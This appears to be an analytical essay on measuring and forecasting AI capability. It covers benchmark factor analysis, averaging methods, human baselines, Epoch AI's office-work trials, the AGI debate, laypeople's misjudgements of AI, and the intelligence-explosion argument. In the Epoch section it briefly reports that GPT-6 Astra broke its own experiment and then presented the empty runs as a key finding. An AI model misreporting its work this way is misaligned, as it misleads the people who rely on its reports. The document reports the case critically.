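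| Models released | Number of models | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In people, a single general factor usually explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores. Among the models of 2023 and early 2024, it explained a larger share than it ever does in people. A model that was better at arithmetic was almost always better at programming too. Krakauer thinks the factor then weakened because developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. He suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a great deal.

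That last step rests on four models, and Krakauer warns that it "cannot be confirmed statistically". If only four models take two unrelated tests, chance alone will typically produce a correlation of nearly 0.6, positive or negative. So even four unrelated benchmarks would, on average, yield a first factor that explained at least 50% of the variance. The 64% figure is not far from that. The 92% figure is much more secure, because with eight models chance would produce nothing close to it.

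When Krakauer pooled all 22 models that had taken the four benchmarks, one factor explained 93% of the variation in their scores. This is partly because newer models are better at everything than older ones. A huge general factor would also appear if children aged six to sixteen all took the same exams, mostly because older children are better at everything. Krakauer corrected for this by asking whether each model did better or worse than its release date would predict, and one factor still explained 81%. But models also share much of their training data, and developers tune them to do well on the very benchmarks in the analysis, whereas people are not designed to do well on IQ tests.

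Ilić and Gignac had studied a much larger sample in 2024, covering 591 models on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They called it achievement, not intelligence, because the scores seemed to reflect crystallised knowledge and showed little sign of fluid reasoning. That reading was reasonable at the time, but it is harder to maintain now that AI systems score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles require very little knowledge.

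Even a strong general factor among models would not put them on the same scale as people. A general factor summarises how members of one population differ, so an ability they all lack contributes nothing to it. If every model scored zero for storing memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, memory would not contribute to the models' general factor, however much it mattered when comparing them with people.

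A single score can also mislead people about which of two models is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index, 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. We should expect the ranking of a language model and a person to depend on the subject much more than the ranking of two language models does.

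### Ninety per cent or zero

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90\%$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$\sqrt[10]{100^9 \times 0} = 0\%$$

So the same ten results could support a headline that AI is nine-tenths of the way to human level and another that it has not started. Both calculations are correct. The arithmetic mean lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another, while the geometric mean lets one very weak ability pull down the whole score, to zero if that ability scores zero. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to small changes near zero. If the system's worst score rose from 0% to 1%, the arithmetic mean would go from 90% to 90.1% and the geometric mean from 0% to 63%.

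Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to avoid choosing between them. Both belong to a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, which punishes weak scores more severely still. Fourati calculates the result for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages them, and he calls the outcome a measure of coherence. He applied it to the ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-4 and GPT-5. (His ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than theirs.)

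| How the ten scores are combined | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to geometric ($p = 0.5$) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0%. The table shows 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. The size of that number is arbitrary, and one ten thousand times larger, though still small, would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 40%. The 24% depends on the same choice, so I would not rely on its exact value.

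Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. But percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit, and a match between them could easily be a coincidence. His better argument is that abilities depend on one another, as when a person needs working memory to reason. He simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. If memory really limits the other abilities, the larger jump is the more accurate forecast.

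The appropriate average depends on what the system is for. A hospital that wants discharge letters written doesn't need a model that can follow a melody, and a model with a poor memory can compensate by keeping notes. An employer who wants to replace a whole person has to consider the weakest ability the job requires. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes one such weakness. In July, Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from experience. Most people would be better at a game after playing it twenty times than on their first evening.

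Every average in this family goes up when any score goes up. A system that matched people on all ten abilities would get 100% whichever average we used, so the dispute over averaging matters only while some ability lags behind, as is the case now.

### Which people took the test?

Aguilera Briones notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, what access each side had, or how much effort each side made. These choices can change the result completely.

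Whether a machine beats the best human score depends partly on how many people were tested. On a scale like IQ, the best of five people picked at random will score about 117 on average, and the best of a thousand about 149. A system that scores 130 would usually outperform everyone in the group of five but lose to about two dozen people in the group of a thousand. Small groups also give imprecise averages, with a standard error of nearly seven IQ points for five people.

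The skill of the human players makes an even bigger difference. In Epoch AI's tests, the best models won over 90% of their runs of Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty, which would impress most people who have tried it. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while Mantell and Stewart give an estimate of 85% for the top human players. The claim that AI beats humans at Slay the Spire could therefore be true of casual players but badly wrong about experts.

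Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare an AI system's work on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index was first released. Although these percentages are low, the same AI work might usually beat that of people picked at random, since most adults could not produce a usable architectural drawing.

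Sometimes models are compared with a human success chosen afterwards. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains. This shows a gap between these models and the best recent human work, but not how the models compare with a typical researcher, since most human attempts don't produce a technique worth copying either.

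Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. A lawyer tested without a search engine is a poor guide to how well lawyers perform, and the same is true of a model tested in a bare chat window, without tools or a place to keep notes. Time and pay matter too. A volunteer on a flat fee has little reason to keep working on a hard puzzle after ten minutes, while a model continues until it runs out of budget. Humans and models can still be compared, but a report of the comparison is incomplete without who the people were, how many took part, and what tools, time and pay they had.

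### Proving theorems and failing at office work

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, and had already helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task.

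In the study's first round, in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The graders' standard was a checklist of what they would require from a member of staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the items on average.

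A score of 65% does not mean that the models did 65% of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in the house style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

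The November round included Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong found that it averaged 82% on the staff checklist and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models score about the same on the index.

How can systems that settle famous mathematical problems fail at this? One reason is that a computer can check a proof. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on any attempt. Over ten thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

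$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

When a program can check the answers, it can pick out one successful attempt from thousands of failures, and the failures don't matter. Epoch AI's tasks allowed only one attempt, and no program can confirm that a chart is clear or that an experiment is worth running.

When a piece of work has to be right in every respect, a model can be very good at nearly everything the job involves and still produce work that someone has to fix. If a report has twenty requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet them all only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time.

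The human standards also differ. No mathematician had solved the open problems, so any correct solution surpasses all previous human attempts. In the office tasks, the model has to match people who do this work every week, know what their colleagues like, and wrote the checklist.

Epoch AI's result has limits. It covers 11 tasks at one small organisation, and real employees usually get comments on a draft before anyone judges it. The researchers had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing it made a result of "none" more likely. The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea that a system that outdoes mathematicians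 can do any desk job.

### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at the University of California San Diego, argued that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. According to Johnson's article for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth across many domains and real competence within them. They say it does not require perfection, mastery of everything or a human-like way of thinking, because no person is perfect or masters everything, and the human brain is only one possible design.

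They then sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that this is already more than we require before calling a person intelligent. Mathematical results from the following months are fair evidence that models have reached the third.

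People who argue that today's models have general intelligence answer the usual objections by comparing models with humans. They reply that people have false memories when critics say that models make things up. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whom nobody thought less intelligent for it. A model's inability to form lasting memories may seem a harder objection to answer, but the American patient Henry Molaison had the same problem after brain surgery in 1953 and still scored above average on IQ tests. If he had general intelligence, a model with the same gap could have it too. But Molaison also needed care for the rest of his life, so an employer may learn little from hearing that a model is "generally intelligent".

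Others regard such claims as unscientific. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) wrote *Position* in response to a 2023 paper that went viral because it seemed to show that a language model had learned a map of the world. Its researchers had found that a simple formula could turn the model's internal numbers for a place name into a latitude and longitude. Altmeyer and colleagues took the coordinates of real places, blurred them, mixed in random numbers and fed everything to a small, untrained neural network. The same kind of formula recovered a rough world map from that network. Since an untrained network has learned nothing, finding a map inside a system cannot show that it understands geography. Altmeyer and colleagues add that large sums of money and the human habit of seeing minds in things make researchers and the public too ready to believe that it does.

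The experiment is a good warning, but it proves less than the paper's title, *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, might suggest. The untrained network received coordinates as input, while the language model had to learn geography from text. The argument is also about what researchers find inside a model, so it doesn't apply to tests of its output, such as whether a proof is correct or a client accepts a drawing.

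A third group would do without the general term. On the view that Aguilera Briones calls deflationary, "is this AGI?" has no yes-or-no answer, and we should ask what a system can do. Krakauer prefers to talk about dimensions of intelligence, with people, animals and machines strong along different ones. This approach fits the evidence best, and it is how I would describe any particular system. The drawback is that Musk's claim is about generality. A voter or an official given a list of a thousand test results would still have to combine them into an overall judgment, and so would face the same problem of averaging.

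Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, takes a middle position. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, but acknowledges that his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs.

These camps mostly agree about the results so far. Their real disagreement may be over what the models' strengths imply about untested tasks, and evidence can settle it. Someone who thinks the models have general intelligence should expect the remaining gaps to be few and to close soon, while someone who thinks they have a collection of separate skills should expect new gaps to keep turning up.

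### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that sceptics raise the standard each time AI meets it. The complaint is fair only against someone who said in advance that a certain result would be enough and then refused to accept it when it came, not against someone who merely proposed a harder test.

The Turing test is the best-known case. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text conversation. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. Hardly anyone changed their mind about AGI as a result. Anyone who had accepted Turing's game as decisive and then dropped it did change their standard after a machine met it. But a machine cannot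 be more human than a human, so a score above the human one suggests that the game partly measures skill at seeming human, which is a decent reason to abandon it. Chen and his colleagues, who are on the other side of the argument, also put the Turing test in their lowest tier.

ARC Prize has kept Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence and replaced only the tests, though it looks more at fault because it is about to release its fourth set of puzzles. Epoch AI's removal of the chart task is similar. The researchers disclosed it, but anyone who tracks the scores over time without knowing about it will underestimate how fast AI is improving.

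The charge of moving the goalposts does not fit Da Pelo and colleagues or Altmeyer and colleagues, because no test score could ever have satisfied them. They object to inferring a human-like mind from behaviour or from patterns inside a model. Since no score could meet that objection, it is not much use for judging capability.

Enthusiasts also change the standard for AGI, usually by lowering it. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. A month later, the same model could not reliably do Epoch AI's work to Epoch AI's standard, and the best published result on the Remote Labor Index, from an earlier model, was 15.8%. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most paid work, so Brockman's claim was premature by his own company's definition.

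I think the charge is fair against some individuals but wrong as a general explanation of why people still disagree. Writing down the standard beforehand, including the people, tasks and conditions, prevents the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues did most of this in October 2025 when they published their ten abilities with a fixed maximum score for each. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, did it on a smaller scale when he tried to get AI to do his job. The AI failed every task he set, and he said publicly that he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

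## Do people judge AI ability correctly from what they see it do?

Few laypeople will ever read an evaluation like Epoch AI's. They judge AI mostly by using it, or by hearing about a chatbot that did something brilliant or absurd. They have to guess from these examples how it will do on other tasks. Such guesses usually work with people, but as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out, one skill is a much poorer guide to similar skills in current AI.

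### Hard for people, hard for AI

Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested for it with school mathematics. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international test for pupils from about age ten to the end of secondary school, and paid adults to answer them online. They measured how hard each question was for people by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult. Its error rate was about the same, nearly a fifth, on questions people found easy and on questions they found hard.

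Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and asked another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants first tried each question themselves, so they had a sense of how hard it was. They earned more for accurate estimates.

| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
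| Estimates for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's real success rate | about 80% | about 80% |

People had a good idea of how often ChatGPT would fail but a poor idea of where. Their average estimate for it was 80%, almost exactly its real score. But for each extra percentage point of human difficulty, their estimates fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT, when the correct drop for ChatGPT was roughly zero.

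The gentler slope for ChatGPT may only mean that people think computers are good at mathematics, not that they project half as much onto ChatGPT as they would onto a person. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of those who were predicting a person's performance, whose estimates fell by 0.35 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

In the next part of the experiment, participants saw how ChatGPT had done on one question and then revised their estimate for a different, hard one. A success raised their estimates more if the first question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. According to the study's regression results, whether that question was easy or hard changed the revision by about 13 percentage points after a success and 5 after a failure. A question's difficulty for people barely predicted ChatGPT's performance, so it should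 not have affected the estimates.

### How much is one mistake worth?

Bayes' rule shows how far a single mistake should change someone's mind. Start with the odds that a person or system is incompetent, then multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the mistake is in each case:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{incompetent})}{P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{competent})}$$

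Suppose a competent person fails an easy question 2% of the time and an incompetent one fails it 50% of the time. An incompetent person is then 25 times as likely to fail it. If you were 90% sure that someone was competent, the odds of incompetence were 1 to 9. After one failure, the odds are 25 to 9, so your confidence that the person is competent should drop to 26%.

Suppose a competent AI fails the same question 18% of the time, as ChatGPT 3.5 did. (The other numbers are invented.) The ratio is then 0.50/0.18, or about 2.8 to 1, so 90% confidence in the AI should drop only to 76%, even though the same silly mistake by a person should make you think they are probably incompetent.

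Three independent silly mistakes from a chatbot together provide evidence of 2.8³, or about 22 to 1, nearly as strong as one from a person. But asking a chatbot the same trick question three times doesn't produce three independent mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to a spectacular success. Suppose someone proves a famous theorem, and you want to know whether they could also run a small research project. Perhaps one in a thousand people who could run the project could prove the theorem, compared with one in a hundred thousand of those who couldn't. The proof is then 100 times as likely to come from someone who could run the project, so if you had put the chance that they could at 50%, it rises to 99%. For an AI, suppose that half of the systems able to run the project could find the proof, and so could a quarter of those unable to. The proof is then only twice as likely to come from a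 system that could run the project, and 50% rises to 67%. This is one reason the proofs of 2026 were a poor guide to how the same generation of models would do at Epoch AI's office work.

These ratios are about what one result implies for other tasks. The result is still direct evidence about the task itself. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, you shouldn't rely on it to count letters, and once a system proves a theorem, anyone who said AI never would was wrong.

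Dreyfuss and Raux also tested reactions to silly mistakes outside the laboratory, using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey can only give answers that people have checked, but it sometimes picks an answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

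The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with a chatbot called Dewey. Everyone saw the same three good answers. One group then saw two useless answers of a more understandable kind, and the other saw two equally useless but stranger ones. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further in the second group. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the first. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the second group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the first, though these percentages represent only about six and fifteen people.

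A strange answer from Dewey is weaker evidence of incompetence than one from a paediatrician would be, because Dewey gave useful answers to most questions and selects answers using a measure of text similarity that differs from a human reader's. The parents' reaction may still have been partly justified, since a badly built chatbot would presumably give strange answers more often, though a study of one chatbot can't show how much more often.

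### Good at one thing, good at everything

People also seem to expect an AI's ability in one area to predict its ability in others more than a person's does. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that scored about as well as the human partners on each topic, so accurate estimates would have been similar for both.

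Among participants who never saw their partner's results, those with a human partner expected the partner to outscore them by 0.8 points out of 12, while those with an AI partner expected a gap of 3.0 points. Other participants saw the real scores after every set, but by the end they still rated the better AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues applied item response theory to participants' estimates, instead of the real scores, to work out how strongly participants thought ability in one topic went with ability in another. This method from educational testing treats a score as depending on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. The perceived correlations were much higher for AI than for people, although the real correlations were similar for both. For instance, participants with a weak AI partner lowered their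 estimates for all four topics after the first round, even though they had been underestimating it at mathematics and video games.

Participants noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but not enough of them. Their expectation had some basis, since Krakauer's general factor among language models suggests that a model that is better than its rivals at one thing tends to be better at others too. Their mistake was to keep that expectation after seeing a particular system's scores.

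A more recent experiment found similar carry-over between everyday tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. When people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, they adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

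This is compatible with the overreaction to silly mistakes, because people can give an easy failure too much weight compared with a hard one and still change their minds too little overall. A user who starts out greatly overestimating or underestimating AI may need a lot of evidence to correct that view.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied what this does to decisions. Participants in another of their experiments worked through 60 mathematics problems and gave each one either to a person or to an AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard ones:

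$$10 \times 0.78 + 10 \times 0.66 = 14.4 \text{ expected successes}$$

Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving everything to people would yield 10.1.

Half of the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers, and the others saw it presented as a "black box". Over-adoption, or giving the AI the easy problems as well as the hard ones, was 34% with Morgan and 15% with the black box. Only 55% of people made the best choice with Morgan, compared with 73% with the black box. The human-like presentation apparently encouraged people to assume that whoever is better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones.

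I would treat the size of that effect cautiously, because the groups had only 58 and 59 members, with about nine and twenty over-adopters respectively. An earlier sample of 309 people also over-adopted less with the black box, but did not make the best choice more often. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the two types "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Over-adoption also lost participants only about one success in twenty problems, while refusing to use the AI at all would have lost them more than four.

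### Why a better model can do worse

If people choose an AI's tasks, its results depend on their judgement as well as its ability. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, wrote this as

$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x$ is a question. $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the questions given to the model that are $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers $x$ correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, but in real use people choose the mix, and they choose differently for different models.

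Their example has two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user tries both and correctly limits the first model to arithmetic. The second looks like a good mathematician, so the user gives it all three kinds of question in equal numbers. The first model is right 100% of the time and the second 67%, although the second can do everything the first can.

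To see how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate. When the questions were paired at random, people usually kept their original estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, didn't change what they expected in arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs where seeing one answer was likely to affect the estimate for the other question. Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones.

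They then trained a small language model to imitate these judgements and used it to compare eight AI models. For a user who would rely on a model whenever it was more likely than not to be right, GPT-4's abilities fitted people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a user who required 99% confidence, as someone might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

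The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people gave GPT-4 and Alpaca almost the same chance, roughly 60%, of answering those questions correctly, which is far too high. The score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 got fewer questions wrong. The study shows more convincingly that people failed to anticipate the mistakes of both strong and weak models.

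A more capable AI can also lead to worse results if people stop checking its work. Qi and Wang (2026) show this in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range of AI capability, improving the AI worsens this problem enough to reduce total output. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

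### Does experience help?

Using AI often may not teach people to judge what it can do, though the evidence is thin. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine choices about matters such as gambling and sharing money, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected GPT-4o to choose much as they had. Participants with more experience of AI predicted no better. The study is about preferences, so it doesn't show that experienced users misjudge ability, but it suggests that familiarity alone doesn't stop people from projecting their own choices onto AI.

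People's impressions of their own AI use aren't reliable either. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI to save them over a minute on a task, and they misjudged the actual saving on all four types of task. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task did. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. So someone who says that AI saves them hours, or that they hardly use it, may be sincere but wrong.

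Skilled professionals can make the same kind of error. Qi and Wang recount a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. Afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time, but they had taken 19% longer. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to today's tools, but the developers' misjudgement of their own work still matters. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a similar case from 2023, in which management consultants did worse with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

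The developers and consultants were still laypeople in AI research, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on AI researchers. Researchers should know that the tasks a model fails at aren't always the ones people find hard, but knowing about a bias doesn't always prevent it.

### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The closest recent test of human projection had mixed results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers arranged for each participant to see one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success.

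Seeing more errors lowered people's average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail at complex ones bid 25, a gap that chance could easily explain. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so a big effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. However, in a questionnaire, people who had seen errors on simple diagrams lowered their opinion of AI's usefulness more.

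Projection mattered much less here, probably in part because participants saw ten results, roughly in order of difficulty, followed by a summary. Participants in the mathematics experiment had seen only one result. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with a pattern of ability unlike a human's if the pattern is clear enough. For example, a calculator's inability to hold a conversation doesn't make people distrust it. Chatbots' abilities are harder to learn because chatbots talk like people and users see their results in no particular order.

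Projection also becomes less misleading on tasks where models rarely make silly mistakes. Models are now so good at mathematics that they would probably no longer fail a fifth of the 414 school questions at every level. If a competent AI now fails an easy question only 2% of the time, a failure is 25-to-1 evidence of incompetence, just as it is for a person. On such tasks, a silly mistake therefore deserves more weight than it did in 2023. Projection can still mislead on other tasks. Someone who has read about this year's proofs would be unlikely to guess that leading models barely improve at a board game with practice.

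The model a person has used must also affect how they judge AI's ability, though nobody seems to have compared the beliefs of people who use free chatbots with those of people who use the best models available. The AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 showed that the gap between models can be very large. Someone who gave up on chatbots after watching GPT-4 fail at a puzzle may have judged that model correctly but would still badly underestimate what AI can do now.

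## Which steps of the argument can a layperson check?

Using a chatbot shows, at best, what one system can do today. A claim that AI will surpass people is about systems nobody has used yet, so it has to rest on an argument. A layperson can check the steps that need only logic, arithmetic or facts that anyone can look up, but other steps need the judgement of people who do the research.

In public debate, people who claim that AI will surpass human intelligence rely mostly on two arguments. One is that AI will improve itself, and the other is that AI will surpass people if measured trends continue.

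### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

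In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this argument into numbered premises. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ if it is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
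3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument would still succeed if superintelligence arrived in 2200, and it does not support a date like Musk's.

For the first premise, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second, he argues that developers will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving. Machine learning is such a method, but having children is not, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. The third premise is Good's reasoning again, and it relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality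 thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The version of the argument people debate now is narrower, because it needs only a machine that is good at AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three steps. First, more capable models do more research work. Second, that work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Third, the extra effort produces more capable models.

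| Step | What checking it demands |
|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the premises | Logic |
| "Intelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout | Logic and careful reading |
| AI can match an average person | Public facts and a choice of definition |
| Developers can keep improving the method that got there | Technical judgement |
| Each gain makes the next one at least as large | Technical judgement |
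| AI already speeds up AI research | Public facts in part, but much of the evidence is secret |
| Nobody stops the process | Political judgement |

### What logic can settle

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Anyone can confirm that Chalmers's argument is valid by following its steps from AI to AI+ to AI++.

Good's original has a gap. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, just as Good says. But the gains multiply to

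$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

so the endless series never gets more than 21% above the people who started it. If every gain stayed at 10%, the machines would be a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. Chalmers himself gives the shrinking series as an example of diminishing returns, and he thinks they may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the argument, treats it as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra intelligence a machine gets back by investing its intelligence in research.

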